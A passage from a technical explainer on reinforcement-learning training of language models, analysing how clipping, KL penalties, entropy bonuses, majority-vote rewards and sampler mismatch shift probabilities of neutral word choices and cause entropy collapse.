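DAPO described a related problem before these analyses appeared. In early training runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. DAPO attributes this to the upper clipping limit, which, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects, lets the probability of a likely token rise much more than that of an unlikely one. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.7 can gain 0.14 before it reaches the limit, while one with probability 0.02 can gain only 0.004. DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, uses separate values for the lower and upper limits, ε_low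 and ε_high, and makes ε_high larger.

In the derivation, raising ε_high weakens the downward push on rare tokens because fewer tokens pass the upper limit. The lower limit still restores rare tokens that have lost probability, so the balance shifts toward rare tokens. With ε_high at 0.25 and ε_low at 0.2, a rare token would be equally far from both limits in log-probability, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. The push just past the upper limit would still be about 56% stronger than the push just past the lower one, so a neutral setting would need a larger gap between ε_high and ε_low.

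Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of ε_low and ε_high on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards. Entropy changed smoothly with both values over most of the range, but it exploded at every ε_high they tried when ε_low was 0.1. This never happened when ε_low was 0.15, so a tight lower limit can raise entropy too far.

They also compared three settings on Qwen2.5-7B using competition mathematics problems, with three training runs per setting. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The first results column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, and the second is its average accuracy on a single attempt.

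| Setting | Solved at least once in 32 | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit kept the answers more varied without lowering average accuracy. This fits the idea that clip-high suppresses rare tokens whether or not they help, although these averages had standard deviations as high as 4.7 points across runs.

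Unequal limits let a trainer control the overall trend in entropy, but they can't remove the bias for every token. The neutral setting depends on how likely the token is, how far the ratios have moved and how often the model succeeds from that prefix, while the same two limits apply to every token in every answer. Removing only the upper limit doesn't make the update neutral either, because the lower limit still favours rare tokens, as the rise in entropy under coin-flip rewards showed.

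Either of two changes removes the clipping bias completely. A trainer can make a single update per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1 but requires new rollouts for each step. Or it can drop both limits and keep the full ratio, but this makes training less stable. When Chen and colleagues trained a distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama model without clipping, the gradients exploded at around step 150 and the model's performance collapsed.

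## Entropy collapse and the penalties that oppose it

Clipping can move entropy in either direction, but in training on real rewards entropy usually falls, often almost to zero. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues call this entropy collapse, meaning that the policy's average entropy drops substantially and ends very low, with most of the probability on a few tokens. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models with three algorithms and saw the same pattern in all of them. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

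Some fall in entropy is desirable, since a model that has learned the right step should vary it less. *Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for training research agents, therefore counts a fall as collapse only if entropy keeps dropping after the reward has stopped rising.

### The covariance formula

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the change in entropy over one update. Let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be how much better token a does than the average choice at the same prefix. For the natural policy gradient, the change is about

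ΔH ≈ −α Cov(log π(a | s), A(s, a))

where the covariance counts each token in proportion to its probability. If the tokens that the model already prefers also earn more, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a rare token earns more, entropy rises. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stays positive in practice, which would explain the steady decline. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, also give the version for plain policy gradients, which has π(a | s) A(s, a) in place of A(s, a).

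If the next word has no effect on the reward, A(s, a) is zero for every token, so the covariance is zero in both versions. Individual rollouts still change the entropy. In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of +0.5, a correct answer containing "So" lowers the entropy of the choice by about 0.0053, and one containing "Thus" raises it by about 0.0125. These changes cancel when weighted by the words' probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, leaving only the much smaller second-order effect of sampling noise.

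Entropy can therefore collapse at choices that affect reward without collapsing at those that don't. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a related result for whole answers. They consider an ideal update, which best balances expected reward against a penalty for leaving the current policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor. Such training could eliminate wrong answers, and lower entropy a great deal, without changing how often "Thus" appears in the right answers.

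Plain softmax updates depart from this ideal when the prefix also offers a worse option. Suppose the model writes "So" with probability 0.6, "Thus" with probability 0.3 and a third word with probability 0.1. Half the answers that follow "So" or "Thus" are correct, and none that follow the third word are. "So" and "Thus" both do better than average, but the expected update to a logit is proportional to the token's probability, so the logit for "So" rises twice as much. By the time the third word has fallen from 10% to 1%, the odds of "So" against "Thus" have risen from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1, even without noise. If the third word were better than the other two, the logit for "So" would fall more than the logit for "Thus", and the odds would move towards even. Reward can therefore change the odds between two equally good words, in a direction that depends on the other options at that prefix.

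The logged average entropy can also fall without any single choice becoming more one-sided. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in right ones at all 12 trained endpoints they compared. A model that gets more answers right will then have a lower average even if the wording of its right answers is as varied as before.

### How an accidental preference becomes hard to reverse

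Collapse matters for neutral wording mainly because later drift slows as one word becomes rare. The table continues the running example, with a learning rate of 0.1, groups of eight and a success rate of 50%. The last column gives the number of steps, without noise, until the model writes "Thus" half the time, if "Thus" now raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

| Probability of "So" | Entropy of the choice | Groups without "Thus" | Steps for chance to move the log-odds by 1 | Steps for a useful "Thus" to reach 50% |
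| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 6% | 3,800 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 92% | 80,000 | 5,400 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 99% | 800,000 | 51,000 |

When "So" has a probability of 0.99, all the rollouts in 92% of groups contain it at the same prefix, and those groups have no effect on the choice. The expected update does not favour "So", but the policy now rarely samples other words, so training produces little evidence that could count against it. Even a word that would raise the success rate from 50% to 60% needs 30 times as many steps to catch up if it starts at a probability of 1% rather than 30%.

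Chance alone would usually take a long time to bring a word's probability to 0.99, but other effects can strengthen a preference that began by chance. For instance, chance updates early in training might raise the probability of "Thus" from 0.3 to just above 0.5, after which the clipping bias would favour "Thus" as the more common word. The final preference would look strong and deliberate even though its direction was due to chance.

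### What drives the collapse

When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on real rewards, its entropy fell from 0.366 to 0.018. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. A model samples its most probable tokens most often, so rewarding sampled tokens should concentrate the probability further, and penalising them should spread it out.

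Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found the same contrast between positive-only and negative-only training. They add that the effect on entropy depends on the token's probability as well as the sign of the advantage. Rewarding a common token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalising a common one raises it.

Sampling frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores compensate for it. With rewards of 0 or 1, right answers have positive advantages and wrong answers have negative ones. Positive-only training gives a token an average weight proportional to its success rate Q. Negative-only training gives it an average weight proportional to −(1 − Q), which also increases with Q. For one update on fresh rollouts, without division by length, both methods therefore favour the same tokens on average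 and leave neutral choices alone. Under the covariance formula, entropy should change in the same direction for both.

The gap between 0.015 and 0.884 must then come from effects that the first-order average leaves out. Clipping probably contributes. Positive-only training can reach only the upper clipping limit, which tends to lower entropy, while negative-only training can reach only the lower limit, which tends to raise it. In positive-only training, most updates also make the policy more committed, and rare, large updates offset them. An optimizer that rescales gradients may not preserve that balance.

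Clipping does not explain all of the collapse either. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, entropy fell to 0.118 even with a single update per batch, when the clip never acts. With two updates per batch, it fell to 0.023. Jin and colleagues also found that less varied training problems tend to lower entropy further, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies numerical precision as another influence.

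How well the covariance formula describes real training depends on its inputs. Hao and colleagues compared advantage-based predictions with measured token-level entropy changes in three models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. They attribute the weak correlations to Cui and colleagues' assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each prefix, had correlations between 0.39 and 0.42.

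Yu and colleagues had much more success, correctly predicting the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs. But their task was easier because they tested a form of the formula based on changes in the logits, not on advantages. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives that, for very small steps, the rate of change of entropy is exactly minus the covariance between the log-probabilities and their own rates of change, whatever caused those changes. The formula reliably converts logit changes into entropy changes, but advantages alone poorly predict how a real network's logits will change.

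### The pull of a KL penalty

A trainer can oppose drift by penalising distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The trainer subtracts β times this divergence from the objective. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common β for tasks with checkable answers.

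For two words, let p be the probability of "So", ℓ its log-odds against "Thus", and ℓ_ref the log-odds in the reference policy. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of "So" is p [log(p / p_ref) − KL], which simplifies to p(1 − p)(ℓ − ℓ_ref). In each step, the penalty therefore changes the logit of "So" by

−αβ p(1 − p)(ℓ − ℓ_ref)

and the logit of "Thus" by the opposite amount. This acts like a spring, since the pull grows with the distance between the current log-odds and the reference.

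Sampling noise works against the spring. If the average advantage at the prefix is zero, each step of noise adds 4α² p(1 − p) Var(A) / G to the variance of the log-odds. The spring shrinks any deviation by a fraction 2αβ p(1 − p) per step, which removes about twice that fraction of the variance. The two balance when

Var(ℓ) ≈ α Var(A) / (βG)

If training could change only one of the two logits, the variance would be half as large, α Var(A) / (2βG). The factor p(1 − p) cancels because it weakens the noise and the penalty's restoring force equally.

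With a learning rate of 0.1, groups of eight, an advantage variance of 0.25 and β at 0.04, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.28. The probability of "Thus" is therefore between about 0.24 and 0.36 two-thirds of the time, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, this range would keep widening. The penalty takes about 600 steps to undo most of a small deviation. With β at 0.001, it would take about 24,000 steps, so it would hardly affect this choice in a run of 1,000.

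The penalty also opposes useful changes, but the reward counteracts it in those cases. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives that the optimal policy under such a penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal reward. If "So" and "Thus" lead to equally good answers, their relative odds under the optimal policy are the same as in the starting model.

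### Why the form of the penalty matters

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens with the K3 formula, whose gradient differs from that of the exact KL divergence. *iGRPO* (2026) shows that the penalty multiplies each sampled token's score by β(π_ref / π − 1). Averaged over both words, the pull on the logit of "So" is β(p_ref − p). This nearly equals the exact pull when p is close to p_ref, but unlike the exact pull, it does not fade as p approaches 1.

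Another common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds γ times the entropy to the objective. It changes the logit of "So" by −αγ p(1 − p)ℓ, which is the exact KL pull with ℓ_ref set to zero. The table compares the three for a reference probability of 0.7. Each entry is the downward pull on the logit of "So", before multiplying by the learning rate and by β or γ.

| Current probability of "So" | Exact KL penalty | GRPO's penalty | Entropy bonus |
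| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.178 |
| 0.99 | 0.037 | 0.290 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.299 | 0.007 |

The gradients of the exact KL penalty and the entropy bonus both shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so these terms are much better at preventing lock-in than at undoing it. At β = 0.04, the exact penalty would take about 4,200 steps to bring the probability of "So" from 0.99 back to 0.9, and GRPO's version would take about 1,200.

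*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes GRPO's gradient as biased because it does not match the exact KL gradient. On average, this bias helps when a preference has locked in by accident. But at a probability of 0.99, about 99% of the pull comes from the 1% of rollouts that contain "Thus", so most groups have almost no pull. The penalty multiplies the scores of those rare rollouts by a weight of 29β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that these weights, which have no upper bound, cause noisy updates and unstable training. DeepSeek corrects the gradient by multiplying the estimate by the probability ratio, but this also brings back the weaker pull near certainty.

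Another common estimate, K1, is the log-ratio log(π / π_ref) of the sampled token. If a trainer adds K1 directly to the loss, its gradient is the token's score, which averages to zero. The penalty therefore adds only noise, for the same reason that a constant reward has no average effect on neutral choices. Shah and colleagues found that this made training unstable at several values of β. Training was stable when K1 was subtracted from the reward instead, which gives the exact KL gradient on average.

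### Pulling towards even odds

An entropy bonus pulls the model towards equal probability for every token, which can change the starting model's wording. In the running example, it pulls "So" from 0.7 towards 0.5 even if no drift has occurred. With a full vocabulary, it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and only the reward or a KL penalty counteracts this.

This makes the weight γ hard to set. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses 0.001 in its comparisons. Jin and colleagues note that a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. They tried an adaptive bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target. With the target set to the starting model's entropy, entropy stayed at 0.31, whereas it fell to 0.018 with ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%,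 compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, so the model evidently could improve without losing most of its entropy.

Because the entropy bonus is weak when the policy is nearly certain of its choices, returning to an earlier policy can be easier than restoring entropy to a collapsed one. The *Long-MDR* recipe restores the last checkpoint before the collapse, including the optimizer state, and resumes training with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Sampling rollouts at a higher temperature makes rare tokens more frequent, but according to *STARE* (2026), it delays collapse without preventing it.

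### Recipes without a KL penalty

Of eight training recipes from 2025 and 2026, five omit the KL penalty, one drops it partway through, and two keep it in some form. These eight are not a representative sample.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | None | |
| Olmo 3 | None | Less restricted updates, with no loss of stability |
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement |
| Aryabhata 2 | None | Not enough memory for a second model |
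| DeepTool | None | |
| Ring-Zero | β = 0.0001 in the first stage, then none | More exploration in later stages |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by subject | Mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none |
| Euston | β = 0.001 | Freedom to move away from the reference |

*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) describes DAPO's change to GRPO's objective, and *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice. *GLM-5* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cite speed and memory as reasons for removing it, and *DeepTool* (2026) lists its coefficient as 0. *Euston* (2026), a recipe for reducing sycophancy in mathematics, keeps a penalty, but one that would barely restrain "So" and "Thus" in the example above.

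There is also a more general argument for dropping the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that developers adopted it when rewards came from a learned model of human preferences, trained on text from the reference policy. Such a reward model may be unreliable on text far from its training data. A program that checks a final answer doesn't have this problem, so the penalty may only slow learning down. But this argument concerns the quality of the reward, and even a perfect reward doesn't favor one neutral wording over another. Without the penalty, training loses the term that would move the probabilities of such wordings back toward their starting values.

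Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that penalises changes only in the distribution among correct answers. It doesn't oppose moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, but it still pulls the wording of right answers towards the reference model's. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics, this penalty gave consistently higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct answers.

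Dropping the penalty can also make training fail. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a 104-billion-parameter model was trained without it, the probabilities computed by the training software and the generating software diverged until the reward crashed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end.

The penalties in those two cases stabilise training, but they would not preserve a model's original wording. The second penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current rollouts, and Ring-Zero replaces its reference with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. If the probability of "Thus" has drifted from 0.3 to 0.4 when the reference is replaced, the penalty then pulls it towards 0.4.

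## Rollouts that are correlated, reused or drawn from another distribution

The proof that neutral choices have a zero expected update assumes that each rollout is sampled independently from the current policy and that its reward does not depend on the other rollouts. Training often violates these assumptions. Rollouts can be correlated, which changes the noise in the update but not its mean. A reward can depend on the answers in other rollouts, so that common answers earn more. The tokens can also come from a distribution other than the current policy, which biases the update even when the rewards are correct.

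### Correlated choices

The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the terms are related. So if the word choices in a group affect none of the group's rewards, the expected update to those choices is zero, no matter how similar the rollouts are.

Correlation does affect the variance. If every pair among G updates has correlation c, their average is as noisy as the average of

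G / (1 + (G − 1)c)

independent updates. This number is the effective sample size. With c at 0.1, eight rollouts count as 4.7, and no number of rollouts can count for more than 10.

For a neutral word and a baseline fixed at the true average reward, the correlation c between two rollouts' updates is the correlation between their word choices multiplied by the correlation between their rewards. Two rollouts that both write "Thus" but succeed or fail independently therefore give uncorrelated updates. Updates from repeated uses of a word within one answer are more likely to be correlated, because those uses all share one reward.

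Suppose an answer has 25 places where either "So" or "Thus" would fit, and training adjusts a single preference between the two words that applies at all 25. The baseline is 0.5 and the model writes "Thus" 30% of the time. The summed update has a mean of zero in every row below.

| How the 25 words arise | Effective number of choices | Standard deviation of the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate draws | 25 | 1.15 |
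| Draws with pairwise correlation 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.11 |
| One draw copied 25 times | 1 | 5.73 |

The last two rows assume that the update scores every use as a fresh choice between 0.7 and 0.3, which could happen if a bug made the software reuse its random numbers. But a language model usually repeats a word because its earlier text is part of its input. Once it has written "Thus", it may write "Thus" at the next opportunity with probability 0.99, and the score for that repeat is only 0.01. The scores at different positions are then uncorrelated, and the standard deviation for the whole answer is about 0.33, lower than for 25 separate draws.

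This kind of habit magnifies the effect of the first choice on the text. If one lucky answer raises the probability of starting with "Thus" from 0.300 to 0.315, the word becomes more common in all 25 places. Habits also make word counts misleading. Suppose eight answers, four right and four wrong, contain 200 uses of the two words. If each use is a separate draw, the gap between the share of "Thus" in right and in wrong answers has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If each answer sticks to one word, the standard deviation is 32 points, because the 200 uses reflect only eight decisions.

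### Cancellation within a group

Subtracting the group mean cancels whatever the rollouts have in common, so correlation within a group can make the update to a neutral choice less noisy. The update's variance is then proportional to (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), where c₁ is the correlation between the rollouts' word choices and c₂ is the correlation between their rewards.

In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such cancellation in real models by dividing the squared length of a batch's summed update by the sum of the squared lengths of the individual updates. This ratio is about 1 if the updates are unrelated and average zero, equals the number of rollouts if they are identical, and falls below 1 if they cancel. They call it an effective sample size, but it corresponds to the factor 1 + (G − 1)c in the formula above. Late in the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics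 problems, the ratio averaged 0.31 with GRPO and 0.82 with DAPO.

Chang and colleagues conclude that many rollouts are redundant. They also found that the measure did not grow in proportion to group size between 2 and 256 rollouts, but this is weak evidence of redundancy because the measure would stay near 1 for unrelated updates at any group size. A value of 0.31 is better evidence that rollouts share much of their gradient and that the shared part cancels. This cancellation is useful for wording common to all the answers because it prevents random changes in that wording's probability.

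Their remedy gives extra positive weight to above-average rollouts whose gradients point in unusual directions. With GRPO, it raised the measure to 0.80 and average accuracy from 66.9% to 69.7%. With DAPO, it raised the measure to 1.00 and average accuracy from 65.8% to 68.2%. But less cancellation did not always come with better results, since plain DAPO had a higher measure than plain GRPO but lower accuracy. The remedy also makes a rollout's weight depend on the words in it, so the expected update to neutral wording is no longer guaranteed to be zero. Chang and colleagues describe the method as deliberately biased.

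### Majority voting

Some trainers have no reference answers and use a majority vote instead. The model answers a problem several times, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one.

Suppose the model answers "12" with probability 0.7 and "15" with probability 0.3, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority in its group of three. A rollout that answers "12" is in the majority unless both of the others answer "15", so its expected reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The expected reward for a rollout that answers "15" is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The more common answer earns 0.40 more on average, whether or not it is right. The choice of answer is therefore correlated with the reward, and the algorithm reinforces the more common answer as it would reinforce a useful calculation.

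Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the exact expected update for two possible answers. If p is the probability of one answer, the expected update to its logit in groups of three is

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

without a baseline. With the group mean as baseline it is two-thirds of this, and with GRPO's division by the standard deviation it is √2 times this. Larger groups give formulas of a different shape but the same sign. The update is zero at even odds, favours whichever answer is ahead, and fades as the policy nears certainty.

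At p = 0.7, F is 0.084, four times the expected update for a word that raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. With a learning rate of 0.1, these updates would raise the log-odds of "12" by 1 in about 54 steps, compared with about 3,800 by chance alone. The effect influences wording only through the final answer. If "So" and "Thus" lead to "12" equally often, they receive the same average reward, and the effect favors neither.

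Majority voting can also make a model give the same answer to every problem. Earlier experiments had found training stable with 128 problems or fewer and unstable with 512 or more, and Ding tried to explain why the collapse seems to depend on the size of the training set. In Ding's model, each of N yes-or-no problems has its own adjustable preference, and a shared parameter shifts all the answers in the same direction. Every problem trains the shared parameter, but each problem's own preference gets only 1/N of the training.

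If half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel. But suppose chance tilts it slightly towards yes. The problems that lean towards yes then push harder, and those that lean towards no push less, so the tilt grows. This continues while the problems are undecided, which for groups of three means probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the tilt has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

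N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

problems, where δ is the size of the initial chance tilt, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F₀ is the value of F at the starting probabilities, and F* is its maximum, about 0.096.

In one set of simulations, with λ at 0.1 and each preferred answer starting at a probability of 0.62, the threshold was about 536 problems. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Runs whose problems all started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

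Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version that could not shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed, and adding a shared parameter back restored the collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The evidence for the predicted threshold is weaker. Forecasts based on the network before training matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network with a forecast risk of zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

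### Sampling from another distribution

Let μ be the distribution that generates the tokens and π the policy whose scores the trainer computes. The average score on the logit of token a is then no longer zero. The sampler picks a with probability μ(a), and the score subtracts π(a) whichever token it picks, so the average is μ(a) − π(a). For a reward-independent choice, the average advantage V(s) − b is the same after every token. The expected update to the logit of a is therefore

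(V(s) − b) (μ(a) − π(a))

where V(s) is the average reward from the prefix and b is the baseline.

Suppose the model chooses between "So" and "Thus", and the sampler writes "So" with probability 0.8 while the trainer computes 0.7. The score on "So" is +0.3 in 80% of samples and −0.7 in the other 20%, an average of +0.1. At a prefix from which the model succeeds 90% of the time whichever word it writes, with a baseline of 0.5, the expected update is 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.04. With accurate sampling, rollouts with "So" would have to succeed 19 percentage points more often than rollouts with "Thus" to produce the same expected update. At a prefix with a 10% success rate, the expected update is −0.04.

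*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes this term as a step that pulls the policy towards the sampler at promising prefixes and pushes it away at unpromising ones. Subtracting the group mean does not remove the term, for the reason Marek and Ryabinin gave. As with division by length, the pulls and pushes can cancel for a preference that the network applies at every prefix, but only if the mismatch is the same at promising and unpromising prefixes.

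A mismatch can arise in several ways.

- **Temperature.** Sampling at a temperature below 1 exaggerates the policy's preferences. A temperature of 0.6 turns 0.7 into 0.8, as in the example, unless the trainer applies the same temperature when it computes the scores.
- **Top-p sampling.** The sampler discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. A discarded word has μ = 0, so its logit falls at promising prefixes and rises at unpromising ones.
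- **Numerical differences.** The program that generates text and the one that computes gradients can disagree even with identical weights.
- **Stale rollouts.** The sampler may still have older weights, either because the trainer reuses rollouts or because the two programs run in parallel and synchronise only occasionally.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the numerical differences between training and inference. They are worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used. Measured in log-odds, the size of the differences hardly depends on how confident the model is. A difference that moves a probability from 0.7 to 0.8 would move 0.99 only to 0.994. The mismatch therefore matters most where the model is undecided,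 such as between "So" and "Thus".

Stale rollouts carry another risk, because the policy's own movement creates the gap between π and μ. Suppose chance has made "So" slightly more likely since the last synchronisation, so π now exceeds μ. At an unpromising prefix, the expected update pushes π further above μ. With a learning rate of 0.1, an average advantage of −0.4 and a sampler refreshed every 64 steps, a small early deviation grows about 2.9-fold before the next refresh. At a promising prefix with an average advantage of +0.4, it shrinks to about a third.

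Li and colleagues found the same contrast between the two sources in training. The numerical discrepancy stayed about constant, while the lag between policy and sampler could reinforce itself through the updates.

### Why the baseline now matters

When the sampling distribution μ differs from the policy π, the baseline multiplies μ(a) − π(a) instead of zero, so it changes the expected update as well as the variance. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how training proceeds if the sampler stays fixed and the trainer doesn't correct for the mismatch.

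When two words are equally good, a baseline below the average reward moves the policy towards the sampler's distribution, which in the example gives "So" a probability of 0.8. If the baseline equals the average reward, the expected update is zero and the policy's probability of "So" stays at 0.7. A higher baseline moves the policy away from the sampler's distribution, so a policy that starts at 0.7 would eventually choose "Thus" almost every time.

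When rewards differ, their theorem shows that the final policy changes abruptly at the same point, where the baseline equals the sampler's average reward. If the baseline is lower, the final policy can keep many options. Once the baseline reaches the average, the policy generally keeps only one, which may not be the best. In a test with 100 options and an average reward of about 0.54, the number of surviving options dropped to one when the baseline crossed that average.

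Arnal and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and refreshed the sampler only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline collapsed. Seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable, and runs with a baseline above the group mean collapsed sooner. The experiment measured accuracy and entropy, not the frequency of neutral words, and 250 steps is an unusually long delay. Lowering the baseline would still tend to preserve such words, because more updates would then move the model towards the sampler's distribution and fewer would move it away.

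### What importance weights repair

The standard correction is the probability ratio π/μ, also called the importance weight. In the example, the weight is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "So" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "Thus". The average weighted score on "So" is

0.8 × 0.875 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 − 0.21 = 0

so the bias disappears at every prefix and for any baseline.

This works only if μ is the distribution that produced the token. The usual ratio in PPO and GRPO often compares the trainer's current probability with its earlier one, which corrects for reuse but misses numerical differences between the trainer and the sampler. Pu and colleagues avoided reuse by making one update per batch, and this ratio was always 1 in their logs. A ratio of 1 means the trainer's two probabilities were equal, but they could still differ from the sampler's.

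Weights also cannot restore words that top-p sampling never produces. If the discarded words have a total probability of 5% under the trainer, the average weighted score on "So" is 0.7 × 0.05 = +0.035 instead of zero. At a promising prefix, training then shifts probability from the discarded words to the ones top-p keeps.

#### Capped weights

Exact weights can be extremely noisy. Yu and colleagues found that on one mixture-of-experts model, the second moment of the weights, which governs the noise, made the bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times as large as it was without a correction. Trainers therefore often cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

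Suppose a rare word has a probability of 0.02 under the trainer but 0.005 under the sampler. Its importance weight should be 4, but a cap of 2 halves it. The average weighted score on its logit is then about −0.010, compared with −0.015 without any correction. About two-thirds of the bias remains, so the rare word becomes less likely at promising prefixes.

A fixed cap acts mainly on unlikely tokens, because the weight of a likely token is rarely far from 1. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as the token's probability rises, so that less of the bias falls on unlikely tokens. Their cap gave the best average accuracy on all three models they tested, although some bias remains.

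#### Prefixes and whole answers

A weight for the current token also doesn't correct for how often each prefix occurs. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this omission biases the gradient in general. The exact correction at position t is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to t. The omission is harmless for neutral choices, because their expected update is zero at every prefix.

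One gap remains when a single reward covers the whole answer, because the reward also depends on the text the sampler wrote after the token. If "Thus" led to more careful work under the old policy but no longer does under the new one, training on old rollouts will still reinforce it. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in the answer would correct this but add much more noise.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly that noise grows. If the log ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the product of the ratios over t tokens has variance exp(tσ²) − 1. When σ is 0.1, the variance is about 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000. The paper's method replaces the product with the geometric mean of the ratios, and the paper reports large gains over GRPO on mathematics.

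A geometric mean is a poor correction for neutral wording, though. At position 500, it turns the ratio of 1.5 for "Thus" into a factor of 1.5^(1/500), or about 1.0008, so nearly all of the local bias remains. GSPO has the same problem because it uses the geometric mean over the whole answer. A correction can therefore make training more stable without removing the bias on words that don't affect the reward.

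#### Subtracting the sampler's average score

Marek and Ryabinin's score centering subtracts μ(a) − π(a) from the score on each logit. If the sampler reports its full distribution, this removes the bias on neutral choices without using large weights. For choices that affect the reward, the update still weights each option by its frequency under μ instead of π.

Li and colleagues compared the corrections by training Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on number puzzles. One sampler stored its weights in a less precise 8-bit format, and another kept the starting weights throughout. In the table, distance is the KL divergence from a model trained with accurate sampling, divided by the divergence between two such models.

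| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | Accuracy | Stale sampler: distance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.50 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.10 | 32.0% |

Training with accurate sampling gave an accuracy of 46.5%. With the 8-bit sampler, each correction alone brought the model about as close to the accurately sampled one as a second accurately sampled run did. With the stale sampler, score centering alone did badly, even though it removes the bias on neutral choices. Most of the remaining damage therefore probably came through choices that affect the reward.

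Capped weights also become less useful as the policy moves away from a stale sampler. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, they kept training close to the accurate runs until step 11, when the weights had become so uneven that the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. Li and colleagues' method refreshes the sampler at that point, which prevented collapses that still occurred when they only limited the weights.

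## Softmax, shared weights and the optimizer

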